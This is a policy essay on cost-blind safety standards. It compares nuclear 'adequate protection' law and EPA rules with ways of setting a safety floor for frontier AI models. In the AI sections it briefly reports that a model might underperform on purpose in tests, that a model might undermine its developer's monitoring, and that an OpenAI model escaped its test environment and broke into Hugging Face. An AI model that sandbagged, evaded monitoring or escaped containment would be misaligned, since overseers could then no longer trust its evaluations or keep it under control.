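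Ten years later the Supreme Court made it much harder to get even that far. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs for lethal injections, and the agency had refused. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. It thought agencies were better placed than judges to weigh whether anyone has broken the law, whether the agency is likely to win, and where its staff are most needed. It added that an agency usually does not coerce anyone when it declines to act.

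That last reason is less convincing for a nuclear plant, because people living nearby bear the risk if the NRC wrongly declines to act. But courts have applied *Heckler* to section 2.206. After the September 2001 attacks, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to shut down the Indian Point plant near New York City until its owner improved security. The NRC refused, and in *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the group's challenge without deciding whether the plant was adequately protected.

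Under the exceptions in *Heckler*, a court may review a refusal if the statute gives the court a standard to apply, or if the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. Paragraph (a)(5) of the backfit rule looks like such a standard, but the duty it imposes begins only when the NRC finds that a backfit is necessary for adequate protection. A petitioner who could prove that the NRC had made that finding and then ignored it would have a good argument. Samuel Collins's memo on Davis-Besse came close to such a finding, but the NRC never issued the order.

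These obstacles apply mainly to decisions about particular plants. An advocacy group can challenge a new rule in court, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did successfully in 1987 and Public Citizen did unsuccessfully in 2009. It can also ask the NRC to write a rule and sue if the agency refuses, although courts review such refusals only lightly. In 2019, for example, the NRC decided to leave flood and earthquake hazards to plant-by-plant review. Opponents could have asked a court to review the final rule, but a later decision not to require changes at one plant would probably fall under *Heckler*.

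### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Even when a court hears a case, it rarely substitutes its own view of what is adequate. The Atomic Energy Act leaves that finding to the Commission. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit called the Act almost unique in giving the agency so much responsibility with so little detailed instruction. Courts also defer because the question is technical. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about the NRC's assumptions on nuclear waste, the Supreme Court wrote that judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

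In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference, the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means. But the Court recognized that the best reading is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion, for instance through a flexible term such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court must then identify the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has used it rationally. One of the Court's examples was a nuclear statute on reporting defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term that Congress told the NRC to define.

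"Adequate protection" fits this description well, so *Loper Bright* probably changes little about how courts review a judgement about whether a particular pump is necessary. It could matter more for the limits of the NRC's discretion, such as whether section 182(a) forbids the NRC to consider cost. That is a question about what the statute means, so the NRC could not change the answer by adopting a new interpretation and asking a court to defer to it. But another appeals court, or the Supreme Court, could read the Act differently from Judge Mikva, whose discussion of cost Judge Williams called unnecessary to the decision.

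The most important nuclear case to follow, *NRC v. Texas* (June 2025), concerned who may sue. A federal appeals court had cancelled an NRC licence for a private storage site for used fuel in west Texas, reasoning that the Atomic Energy Act did not authorize it. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that neither the state nor a local landowner could challenge the licence because neither had become a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. Texas had only commented on a draft environmental study, and the NRC had refused to admit the landowner. The Court did not decide whether the Act allowed the licence. The ruling gives the NRC more control over who can challenge a licensing decision, including its finding of adequate protection, because challengers must first become parties to the agency's own proceeding.

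Another lawsuit raises the kind of question that *Loper Bright* leaves to judges. In December 2024 Texas, Utah and the reactor company Last Energy argued that the Act does not require an NRC licence for some very small reactors. If a court agreed, those reactors would not need an NRC licence, and the agency would not have to find that they provide adequate protection.

### White House review

Presidents have long required most federal agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review, but they exempted independent commissions such as the NRC. Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed in February 2025, ended the exemption. The NRC must now submit significant proposed and final rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, before publishing them.

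That office mainly examines costs and benefits, which is reasonable for improvements beyond adequate protection. For a rule the NRC considers necessary for adequate protection, the reviewers can still ask for cost estimates, and the NRC often prepares them anyway. But if the reviewers think the rule is too expensive, the 1987 decision prevents the NRC from changing its finding for that reason. They could instead question whether the rule is necessary, without mentioning its cost.

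White House review applies to rules, but not normally to orders to particular owners or decisions to do nothing. The NRC acted by order after Fukushima, and a future Commission could do the same to avoid review. The White House also has less to review when the NRC leaves a hazard to plant-by-plant decisions.

Executive Order 14215 also makes the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law binding on executive branch employees. If the Attorney General concluded that the Act allowed the NRC to weigh cost when it defines adequate protection, the agency's lawyers could not argue otherwise. Courts could reject that interpretation, but only if someone with the right to sue brought a case.

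The President can also influence the content of rules more directly. In its July 2026 proposal on reactor licensing, the NRC acknowledged that some of the changes "had not been advanced as regulatory priorities" until Executive Order 14300 prompted it to speed up its work. The NRC estimated that the proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

### Removing commissioners

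By statute, the President may remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, who said he had been given no cause.

A year later, the Supreme Court made such limits very hard to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), it voted six to three to strike down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 precedent behind it. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the President, so the President must be free to dismiss them.

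*Trump v. Slaughter* did not directly concern the NRC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court treated issuing binding regulations and deciding cases within the agency as executive powers, and the NRC does both. Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026).

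A President who can dismiss commissioners can influence the label without giving them instructions about it. Commissioners who expect to lose their jobs over an expensive requirement may decide that existing protection is adequate. Under a President who favours stricter regulation, they could face the opposite pressure. Dismissing a commissioner could also change the result of a vote as close as the three-to-two vote in 2019.

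The Court did not settle whether the President may also directly dismiss officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. The answer could matter for the head of the NRC staff, who decides owners' final appeals within the agency.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could limit a President's control by requiring more than a simple majority for a commission to act. At the NRC, that might force the President's appointees to win over a commissioner from the other party. The rule would also make it harder for the commission to find that a plant needs more protection. If too few commissioners agreed, the plant would normally keep running under its existing requirements.

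## Have other cost-blind safety standards avoided these fights?

Outsiders struggle to check the NRC's judgement of adequate protection partly because they have no figure to compare it with. Congress has also barred regulators from considering cost in laws on toxic air pollutants, common pollutants such as soot, and cancer-causing chemicals in food. Under those laws, regulators have applied published numbers or an outright ban. These clearer limits settled some arguments, but many others shifted to disputes over the risk estimates or the scientific evidence, or were taken to Congress.

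### Vinyl chloride and the meaning of "safe"

In Section 112 of the Clean Air Act, Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970 to limit hazardous air pollutants to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety". Most of the pollutants EPA listed cause cancer, and scientists could not identify a risk-free dose. Read strictly, the section seemed to require zero emissions, which EPA said would end steelmaking, oil refining, and coal and nuclear power generation.

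EPA tried to avoid that result when it regulated vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. In 1976 it set limits that plants could meet with the best available control technology. It expected these limits to cut emissions by 95 percent, but it did not say whether the remaining risk was safe. It proposed stricter limits in 1977 to settle a lawsuit, then withdrew them in 1985, partly because of their cost. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA could not consider cost and had to set the limit at zero.

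In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), all 11 D.C. Circuit judges who heard the case rejected both positions. They ruled in the same summer as the reactor decision, and Judges Mikva and Williams took part in both cases. Judge Bork, writing for the court, was troubled by an answer from EPA's lawyer, who had said that EPA could set a limit of 99 parts per million for a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 if a lower limit would cost far too much.

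Bork divided the task into two steps. EPA must first decide what level is "safe" by looking only at the risk to health. It may then set a stricter limit to provide the ample margin, and may consider cost and feasibility in doing so. Safe does not mean free of risk, so EPA has to decide which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live", and the court did not tell it how to do that.

These steps resemble the two tiers of reactor law. But EPA had to determine what risk was acceptable before it could consider cost, whereas the NRC usually presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with the rules.

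### The 1-in-10,000 benchmark

EPA developed its method while regulating benzene, which causes leukaemia. In 1988 it proposed four ways to define acceptable risk. One was to weigh all the health evidence case by case. The other three each used a single limit: one cancer case a year in the whole exposed population, a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, or a lifetime risk of 1 in a million for that person.

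The final rule, EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), combined them. EPA would generally presume a risk acceptable if it was no higher than about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. It would also consider other health information, such as how many people were exposed and how strong the evidence was. In the second step, when it could consider cost, it would try to keep as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million.

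Because the benchmark was "presumptive" and not "a rigid line", EPA could accept a higher risk or reject a lower one. EPA also had to decide how far to trust its risk estimates, which assumed a hypothetical person who breathed the highest modelled concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. EPA regarded the result as an upper bound, so when a plant exceeded the benchmark, the agency could say that the true risk was probably lower than the estimate.

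| Source of benzene | Lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 | Acceptable, no new controls |
| Storage vessels | 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 | Acceptable, but cheap controls required |
| Equipment leaks | 6 in 10,000 | Existing controls sufficient |
| Coke by-product plants, uncontrolled | 7 in 1,000 | Unacceptable |
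| Coke by-product plants, with new controls | 2 in 10,000 | Acceptable |

Coke by-product plants recover chemicals from the gas given off when coal is baked into coke for steelmaking. EPA accepted an estimated risk of twice the benchmark there because the estimate assumed that the plants would run at full capacity for 70 years, although the industry was shrinking. It also estimated that only about 100 people would face a risk above 1 in 10,000. For storage vessels, EPA said that the higher estimate rested on faulty tests. For equipment leaks, it believed that better data would lower the estimate to about the benchmark, but it had not yet produced a better one.

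Each explanation may be sound, but in all three cases EPA found that the estimate above the benchmark overstated the risk. The coke plant decision also raises the suspicion, familiar from the NRC, that feasibility influenced the outcome. The strictest controls that EPA analysed would still have left the risk at 2 in 10,000, so a rigid limit might have forced some plants to close. EPA could not lawfully consider closures when it decided what risk was acceptable, and it gave only health-related reasons. Outsiders cannot prove that feasibility influenced the decision, but they can at least see the estimate, the benchmark and EPA's reasons for accepting the gap.

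The choice of whose risk to measure mattered as much as the numerical limit. Every entry in the table would have failed a limit of 1 in a million for the most exposed person, but all except the uncontrolled coke plants would have passed a limit of one cancer case a year, because few people lived close enough to face the highest risks. In comments on the proposal, Travis (1988) argued for basing the acceptable level of risk on the exposed population.

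The NRC could take a middle course, as EPA did in its benzene rule, and set a risk benchmark that officials may depart from. The benzene rule suggests that such a benchmark would help most in extreme cases. EPA rejected a risk 70 times the benchmark, but it relied on judgement to decide about risks two to six times the benchmark. Because estimates of reactor risk are so uncertain, many disputed backfits would probably fall into the range where officials must use judgement.

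Disagreement about acceptable risk also hampered section 112, according to Marchant and Brownell's *Vinyl Chloride* (1989), as did the dispute over which factors EPA could consider. By 1986 EPA had listed only eight pollutants under the section. In 1990 Congress changed the order of the work. EPA now sets limits based on the best achievable control technology, then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to require more, as described in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Organic Hazardous Air Pollutants*. Congress kept the benzene approach for that later stage. EPA and its critics still argue about acceptable risk, but plants no longer have to wait for that dispute to be resolved before they install controls.

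### A limit that changes with the evidence

EPA sets national limits on outdoor concentrations of six common pollutants, including ozone and fine particles. Section 109 of the Clean Air Act requires each limit to be "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. After EPA tightened two of the limits in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and several states argued that it should have considered cost. They said an expensive standard could close industries and impoverish workers, and so do more harm than good to health. Judge Williams had made much the same point about reactors ten years earlier.

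In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), Justice Scalia called the possibility of such harm "unquestionably true", but he held for the Supreme Court that Congress had barred EPA from considering cost when it set air quality limits and had addressed the problem elsewhere in the Clean Air Act. The Court also rejected the argument that Congress had to specify how much pollution is too much. It read the Act's word "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and allowed EPA to work out the number.

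The challengers suspected that EPA was secretly considering cost. Scalia replied that a court could strike down a standard if someone proved this, but that the suspicion was no reason to change the law. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, thought EPA had enough discretion to avoid ruining industries without considering cost. For example, EPA could consider how much risk people ordinarily tolerate in a given context. People call football equipment "safe" despite risks they would never accept in drinking water. That discretion makes the ban on considering cost workable, but it also makes it harder to detect whether EPA has secretly considered cost.

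The argument has continued over the limit on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. EPA set the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 and lowered it to 12 in 2013 and 9 in 2024. Scientists have not found a concentration below which the harm stops, so the evidence alone does not determine where to set the limit.

The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) describes how two heads of EPA chose different limits. In 2020, EPA's independent scientific advisers disagreed about whether to keep the limit at 12. Some thought the evidence of harm was too uncertain to justify a change, while others pointed to studies that had found harm below the limit. President Trump's EPA head kept it at 12. Under President Biden, EPA reviewed newer studies, and its advisers all agreed that the limit should be lower. Most recommended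 8 to 10, and a minority thought 10 to 11 would be enough. EPA chose 9. The new studies help explain why it lowered the limit, but choosing 9 over 10 was still a judgement about how much risk to accept.

Industry groups and states sued. In November 2025, after Trump had returned to office, EPA asked the court to cancel its own rule, partly because the agency had ignored cost. The court refused in June 2026, and Kentucky and 24 other states asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* raises a narrower question than *Whitman* did. It asks whether EPA may consider cost when deciding to revise a limit before the review that the Act requires every five years. Cost would then affect when EPA revises a limit, but would not directly affect the new limit. But if EPA delayed a revision because a stricter limit would be expensive, people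 would keep breathing air that the latest evidence might show to be unsafe.

Both supporters and opponents of a stricter limit can use the power to act early. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take* (2026) stresses that this power lets EPA respond faster to new science. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out that the present EPA, which wanted to reconsider the 2024 limit, could now do so without the thorough review that the Act requires every five years.

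The limit is still useful despite these fights. Monitors measure the particles, so a state can compare its readings with the limit without asking EPA what "requisite" means. While the lawsuits continued, the average national concentration fell by 43 percent over the first two decades of this century, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's petition. That figure does not show how much of the fall was due to the limits.

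The Act also allows regulators to consider cost after EPA sets a limit. States choose which sources must cut emissions and can look for the cheapest way to comply, and EPA can extend some deadlines. An official who thinks a limit will be expensive therefore has lawful ways to reduce the burden without claiming that dirtier air is safe.

Deadlines in the Act also make delay easier to challenge. EPA has to decide which areas exceed a new limit before states must clean them up, and it had not done so for the 2024 limit. In July 2026 a federal court ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027 (Silva 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). The court could enforce a deadline without deciding what level of pollution was safe. Someone who asks the NRC to act on a dangerous plant usually has no such deadline to rely on.

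### The ban on cancer-causing additives

In 1958 Congress tried to leave regulators no say in how much cancer risk from food additives was acceptable. The Delaney clause prohibited approval of any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, regardless of the size of the risk, the additive's benefits or the cost of doing without it. Chemists later learned to detect much smaller traces, and tests identified more substances that caused cancer in animals at high doses. The ban therefore came to cover risks that regulators considered trivial.

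Pesticides caused the most trouble. The law treated a pesticide residue in processed food as an additive if processing had concentrated it above the limit for the raw crop. For raw crops, EPA could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks. It could therefore allow a pesticide on fresh tomatoes and still have to ban it in tomato paste, even if the risk from the paste was tiny.

In 1988 EPA announced that it would make an exception to the Delaney clause for negligible risks, and it relied on this exception to keep four pesticides in use. The Ninth Circuit rejected the exception in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), holding that the clause banned cancer-causing additives however small the risk and that only Congress could change it. The D.C. Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 1987 about a matching clause for food colours and cosmetics. Judge Williams's opinion applied that clause strictly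 even though the estimated lifetime risk from one of the dyes was only 1 in 19 billion.

The argument then moved to Congress, which had intervened before. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause. EPA must instead find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a residue, whether the food is raw or processed. With narrow exceptions, EPA still may not consider a pesticide's benefits when it applies that standard.

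The new wording closely resembles the NRC's "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". After nearly four decades with an absolute ban, Congress again required regulators to judge how much risk was acceptable. But it gave EPA more guidance than the NRC has. A House committee report referred to a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in a million, and the Act calls for an extra tenfold margin of safety for children unless reliable data support a different one.

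The ban still applies to other additives, but regulators have not always enforced it promptly. In 1990 the FDA banned the dye Red No. 3 from cosmetics because it caused cancer in rats. The agency did not revoke the dye's approval for food until January 2025, when it also said that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans. Critics can fault the clause for forcing a pointless ban if they think the dye is harmless, or the FDA for waiting 35 years if they wanted the law enforced.

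### What the NRC could borrow

A numerical limit for reactors would probably work more like the benzene benchmark than the limit on fine particles. Instruments can measure fine particles in the air every day, but the NRC would have to compare its limit with a modelled estimate of accident risk.

An absolute limit would give NRC officials more reason to find such estimates too high whenever they thought the resulting backfit unreasonable. The Delaney clause created a similar problem for EPA. It left the agency no lawful way to allow a trivial risk, so EPA tried to create an exception. A presumptive limit would give NRC officials less reason to dispute the estimates, but it would leave close cases to judgement.

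The scheduled review of air quality limits may be easier to copy, because it would not require the NRC to define adequate protection by a number. EPA must review each limit every five years and explain any important departure from its scientific advisers' recommendations. The Atomic Energy Act does not require the NRC to reconsider the level of adequate protection on any schedule, and the agency has tended to do so after disasters. Under a similar duty, the NRC would have to explain at regular intervals why the current level was still adequate, and a court could order it to finish a late review. Commissioners could still disagree about whether the level was adequate, as successive heads of EPA have about air quality limits.

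## Could a cost-blind safety floor for AI escape the same fights?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws covering the most advanced AI models, and members of Congress have proposed more. Few of these measures contain a cost-blind floor, a minimum level of safety that a developer must reach whatever the expense. Most let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, or count a model's benefits in its favour. A legislature could still write such a floor, and its regulator would have some advantages that the NRC lacks. But somebody would have to decide when a model fell below the floor, and the developer would often stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from that decision.

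### State and European rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models, those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer reduces that risk. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. But the law does not set the thresholds, so a developer can consider cost when it writes them, and can change them later if it publishes its reasons.

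The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature passed it in 2025, went further and would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks of this kind.

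The clearest cost-blind rules are in the EU's AI Act. Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of "social scoring", and a company cannot defend a banned product by showing that a safer one would be expensive. As with the Delaney clause on food additives, people can still argue about what the bans cover. The ban on manipulative techniques, for example, applies only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The bans also cover only particular uses of AI, so they do not set a level of safety for a general-purpose model.

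For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over the model. Developers can show compliance by following a July 2025 code of practice, which commits them to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable". Each developer writes its own criteria for this, usually as levels of capability, and must allow a margin for error. The code has no figure for acceptable risk, so what a company can afford could influence its criteria.

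In 2024, an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That August, Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, replaced the phrase with a duty to take "reasonable care". The change mattered because reasonable assurance, as in nuclear law, is about how confident people can be in the result, while reasonable care, which comes from negligence law, is about how the developer behaved. Courts often judge that behavior by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so a developer could have argued that a very expensive safeguard went beyond reasonable care.

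Even the first wording was not clearly cost-blind, because somebody had to decide which risks were "unreasonable". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the bill, which Newsom vetoed, would also have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

### The proposals in Congress

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that they took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill.

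The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have required private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether the largest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defined this as mitigation "adequate to ensure" that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a more useful model could lawfully be more dangerous, whereas adequate protection of the public from a reactor does not depend on how useful the reactor is.

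A developer could have been fined for failing to hire a verifier or respond to the verifier's report, but the bill left later regulations to specify when corrective action became mandatory. The Commerce Secretary would also have had a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of that risk is cost-blind, but the Secretary "may" issue such an order, whereas the NRC "shall always require" what it finds necessary for adequate protection. A Secretary could therefore find that a model presented such a risk and still decline to issue an order because it would be too expensive.

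By December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would require models to meet government safety standards and would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

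Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She meant that states could adopt stronger protections, not that the regulator would have to ignore cost.

| Rule | Who decides what is safe enough | Can cost or benefit move the line? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The developer | Yes, when the developer writes its framework |
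| Banned uses in the EU AI Act | EU legislators | No |
| EU code of practice | The developer, under EU supervision | Possibly, because "acceptable" has no figure |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A licensed verifier | Yes, benefits count in the model's favour |
| Emergency orders in the same bill | The Commerce Secretary | Not in the finding, but the Secretary may decline to act |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Depends on the test for approval |
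| SAFE AI Act | The new regulator and the Commerce Secretary | Depends on how they set the standards |

If Congress passed a licensing or standards law that did not mention cost, the courts would have to decide whether the regulator could consider it. The Atomic Energy Act had been in force for three decades before a court answered that question for reactors.

### An invented model

Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its users expect to gain $2 billion a year from it. Evaluators estimate a 1 in 500 chance each year that criminals will use it to attack hospitals and power companies, killing 200 people and doing $3 billion of damage. The developer could add a screening system that checks who is using the model and blocks suspicious requests. This would lower the chance to 1 in 2,000 but cost $100 million a year, mostly from lost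 customers.

The screening system would fail a cost test like the NRC's. The NRC values a statistical life at $12.6 million, and at that value one attack would do about $5.5 billion of harm. The expected loss is about $11 million a year without screening and $3 million with it, so the developer would spend $100 million to prevent about $8 million of expected harm.

The model would pass the July FRONTIER Act's test without any screening, because its $2 billion in benefits far outweighs the $11 million in expected harm. On these figures, it would still pass if the attack happened once every three years. The bill did not tell verifiers to convert deaths into dollars, and a verifier could give more weight to a disaster than to the same number of separate deaths. But because the test compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, it gives the developer no reason to add even a cheap safeguard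 once the benefits are large enough.

A cost-blind floor would exclude both the $100 million and the $2 billion from consideration. An AI model's usefulness to hospitals does not make it safer, just as the public's need for power does not make a reactor safer. A legislature could define the floor in at least four ways: as a maximum risk, a list of dangerous capabilities, a list of safeguards, or whatever a regulator judges necessary.

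### A numerical limit on risk

Suppose the law allows no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack killing more than 50 people. The invented model meets that limit only with screening, so the developer has to install the screening system. The limit would not need rewriting for each new model, and outsiders could compare the published estimate with it.

The estimate would be much harder to defend than one for a reactor. Engineers have decades of data on how often pumps fail, but evaluators of the model would have to guess how many criminals would attempt such an attack, how much the model would help them, and how often defenders would stop them. A second evaluator might assume that the criminals could do nearly as well with other tools and put the model's contribution at 1 in 5,000, in which case the model would meet the limit without screening.

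Cost could still affect the decision through the choice between those estimates. The developer would prefer the second one because it would save $100 million a year, and a regulator who thought the screening system unreasonable could accept that estimate without mentioning money. When the EPA set limits for benzene, it found in several cases that an estimate above its benchmark overstated the risk.

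Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that limits on risk are more principled than limits on capability but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They also thought that regulators should ultimately set the risk limits, and that these limits could guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improved.

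The numbers in the American proposals do not solve the problem, because they describe the size of a disaster, not its probability. The July FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The attack in the example is easily large enough to meet that threshold. But the bill did not establish whether a 1 in 500 chance is "material", so two officials with the same estimate could disagree.

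The legislature would also have to decide which risks to add together. If the developer offered three models, each with a risk of 1 in 1,500, every one would meet the limit, but together they would create the same 1 in 500 risk that the law forbade for one model. A limit on each developer's total risk would prevent that, though it could encourage developers to split into smaller companies. A national limit would avoid both problems, but the regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among competitors, each of which could argue that another's model should change instead.

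### A list of dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold relies on a test of the model rather than a forecast of an attack. The law might require strong safeguards for any model that, without human help, breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's network in at least half of its attempts. Testers could repeat the test hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a reactor accident.

The result would still depend on how hard the testers tried. Suppose the invented model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts, but reaches 60 percent when testers give it better tools and more time. The developer could say that few criminals would have those tools. The regulator could reply that criminals will have months to improve their methods, while the testers had two weeks. Evaluators would also have to consider whether the model was underperforming on purpose. The July FRONTIER Act treated some similar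 deception, in which a model undermines its developer's monitoring, as an incident the developer must report.

Cost could affect both the choice of threshold and the amount of testing, and competition can also bring it back into safety decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to them. This is sensible if one company's restraint no longer prevents any harm, but it means the required level of safety can fall because a competitor ignored it.

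The list would need frequent revision, since a model could be dangerous in a way that nobody had listed. Even the thresholds for which models a law covers can become outdated. The July FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it let officials raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing, dangerous models could fall outside the law.

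People could also agree that a developer had crossed a threshold but disagree about which condition it had met. For example, a company's safety policy might have a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one.

The company might base its announcement that it had met the threshold on what it expected from future models rather than on anything it had observed. An outside evaluator might reply that progress had already sped up, and that the company's latest risk report had understated this.

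These positions would not necessarily conflict, because a company can be progressing faster without having shown that its current models meet the threshold by themselves. But the stated ground for a finding would matter, because a finding based on observation could suggest that the company had crossed the threshold some time ago, perhaps before its latest report, while one based on expectation would not. After Fukushima, the NRC faced a similar choice between the necessity and redefinition exceptions.

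Outsiders could not easily settle the matter if the company kept its evidence secret. It might have a good reason to, since details of how it sped up its research could help competitors do the same. Such a policy would still improve on the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse in one respect, because the company could act on an expectation without first proving that the danger had arrived. But the company would apply its own threshold and control the evidence others needed to check the result.

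If Congress passed it, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to track how far AI systems develop later models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Act would not define how much acceleration is too much, but a regulator would no longer have to rely on each company's account of how much is happening.

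### A fixed list of safeguards

The law could avoid measuring danger by requiring every frontier developer to take the same precautions, such as identity checks, protection against model theft, and a tested way to shut the model down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a guaranteed shutdown capability. Lieu's office presented it as a response to recent incidents, including one in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

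An inspector can check fairly easily whether a safeguard exists, so this design leaves the least room for argument about the label. The developer in the example would have to install a screening system even if everyone disagreed about the chance of an attack. It would also be easier to treat developers equally, since each would face the same list.

But a safeguard can exist without working well. The developer might install a $5 million system that blocks only the most obvious requests and lowers the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 550. If the law requires only "a screening system", the developer has complied. To rule out this cheap system, the regulator would need to specify how many dangerous requests a system must catch, and the parties would again be arguing about tests.

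The NRC has the same problem when owners offer a cheaper way to reach the same level of protection. An AI regulator would probably want to accept equivalent safeguards, because a fixed list could prevent developers from using better ones. Cost could then influence each decision about equivalence. Officials might accept a slightly less protective system because it saved a lot of money.

The list would also become outdated quickly. A screening system that stops one generation of models from helping criminals may be useless if the next generation can pursue an attack through many innocent-looking requests. Until the regulator changed the list, a developer could follow every item and claim that its model was safe enough, much as the NRC presumes that a reactor that complies with its rules provides adequate protection.

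Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance organization Fathom, made a version of this argument when the FRONTIER Act appeared. According to Capitol Releases, he said "freezing" perfect rules in place would not work because AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. He preferred competing private verifiers who would be accountable for results. That would let methods change faster, but deciding what is safe would again depend on someone's judgement.

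### A regulator's judgement

The last design most resembles adequate protection. A regulator would examine all the evidence and decide whether a model was safe enough. It could notice dangers that were not on any list and change its view with each new model. For the invented model, it might read both risk estimates, watch the tests and conclude that screening was necessary.

The regulator might also hear from the developer that screening would cost $100 million a year, and from hospitals that wanted the model quickly. It could then find the lower estimate more convincing. Nobody could tell from its written reasons whether cost had influenced that decision.

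Much would depend on who has to act when the regulator is unsure. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before release, so an unresolved doubt could keep the model off the market. Hashim and colleagues describe this as, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary had to find an imminent catastrophic risk to stop a model, so an unresolved doubt would usually have left it in use. The same arrangement caused trouble at Davis-Besse.

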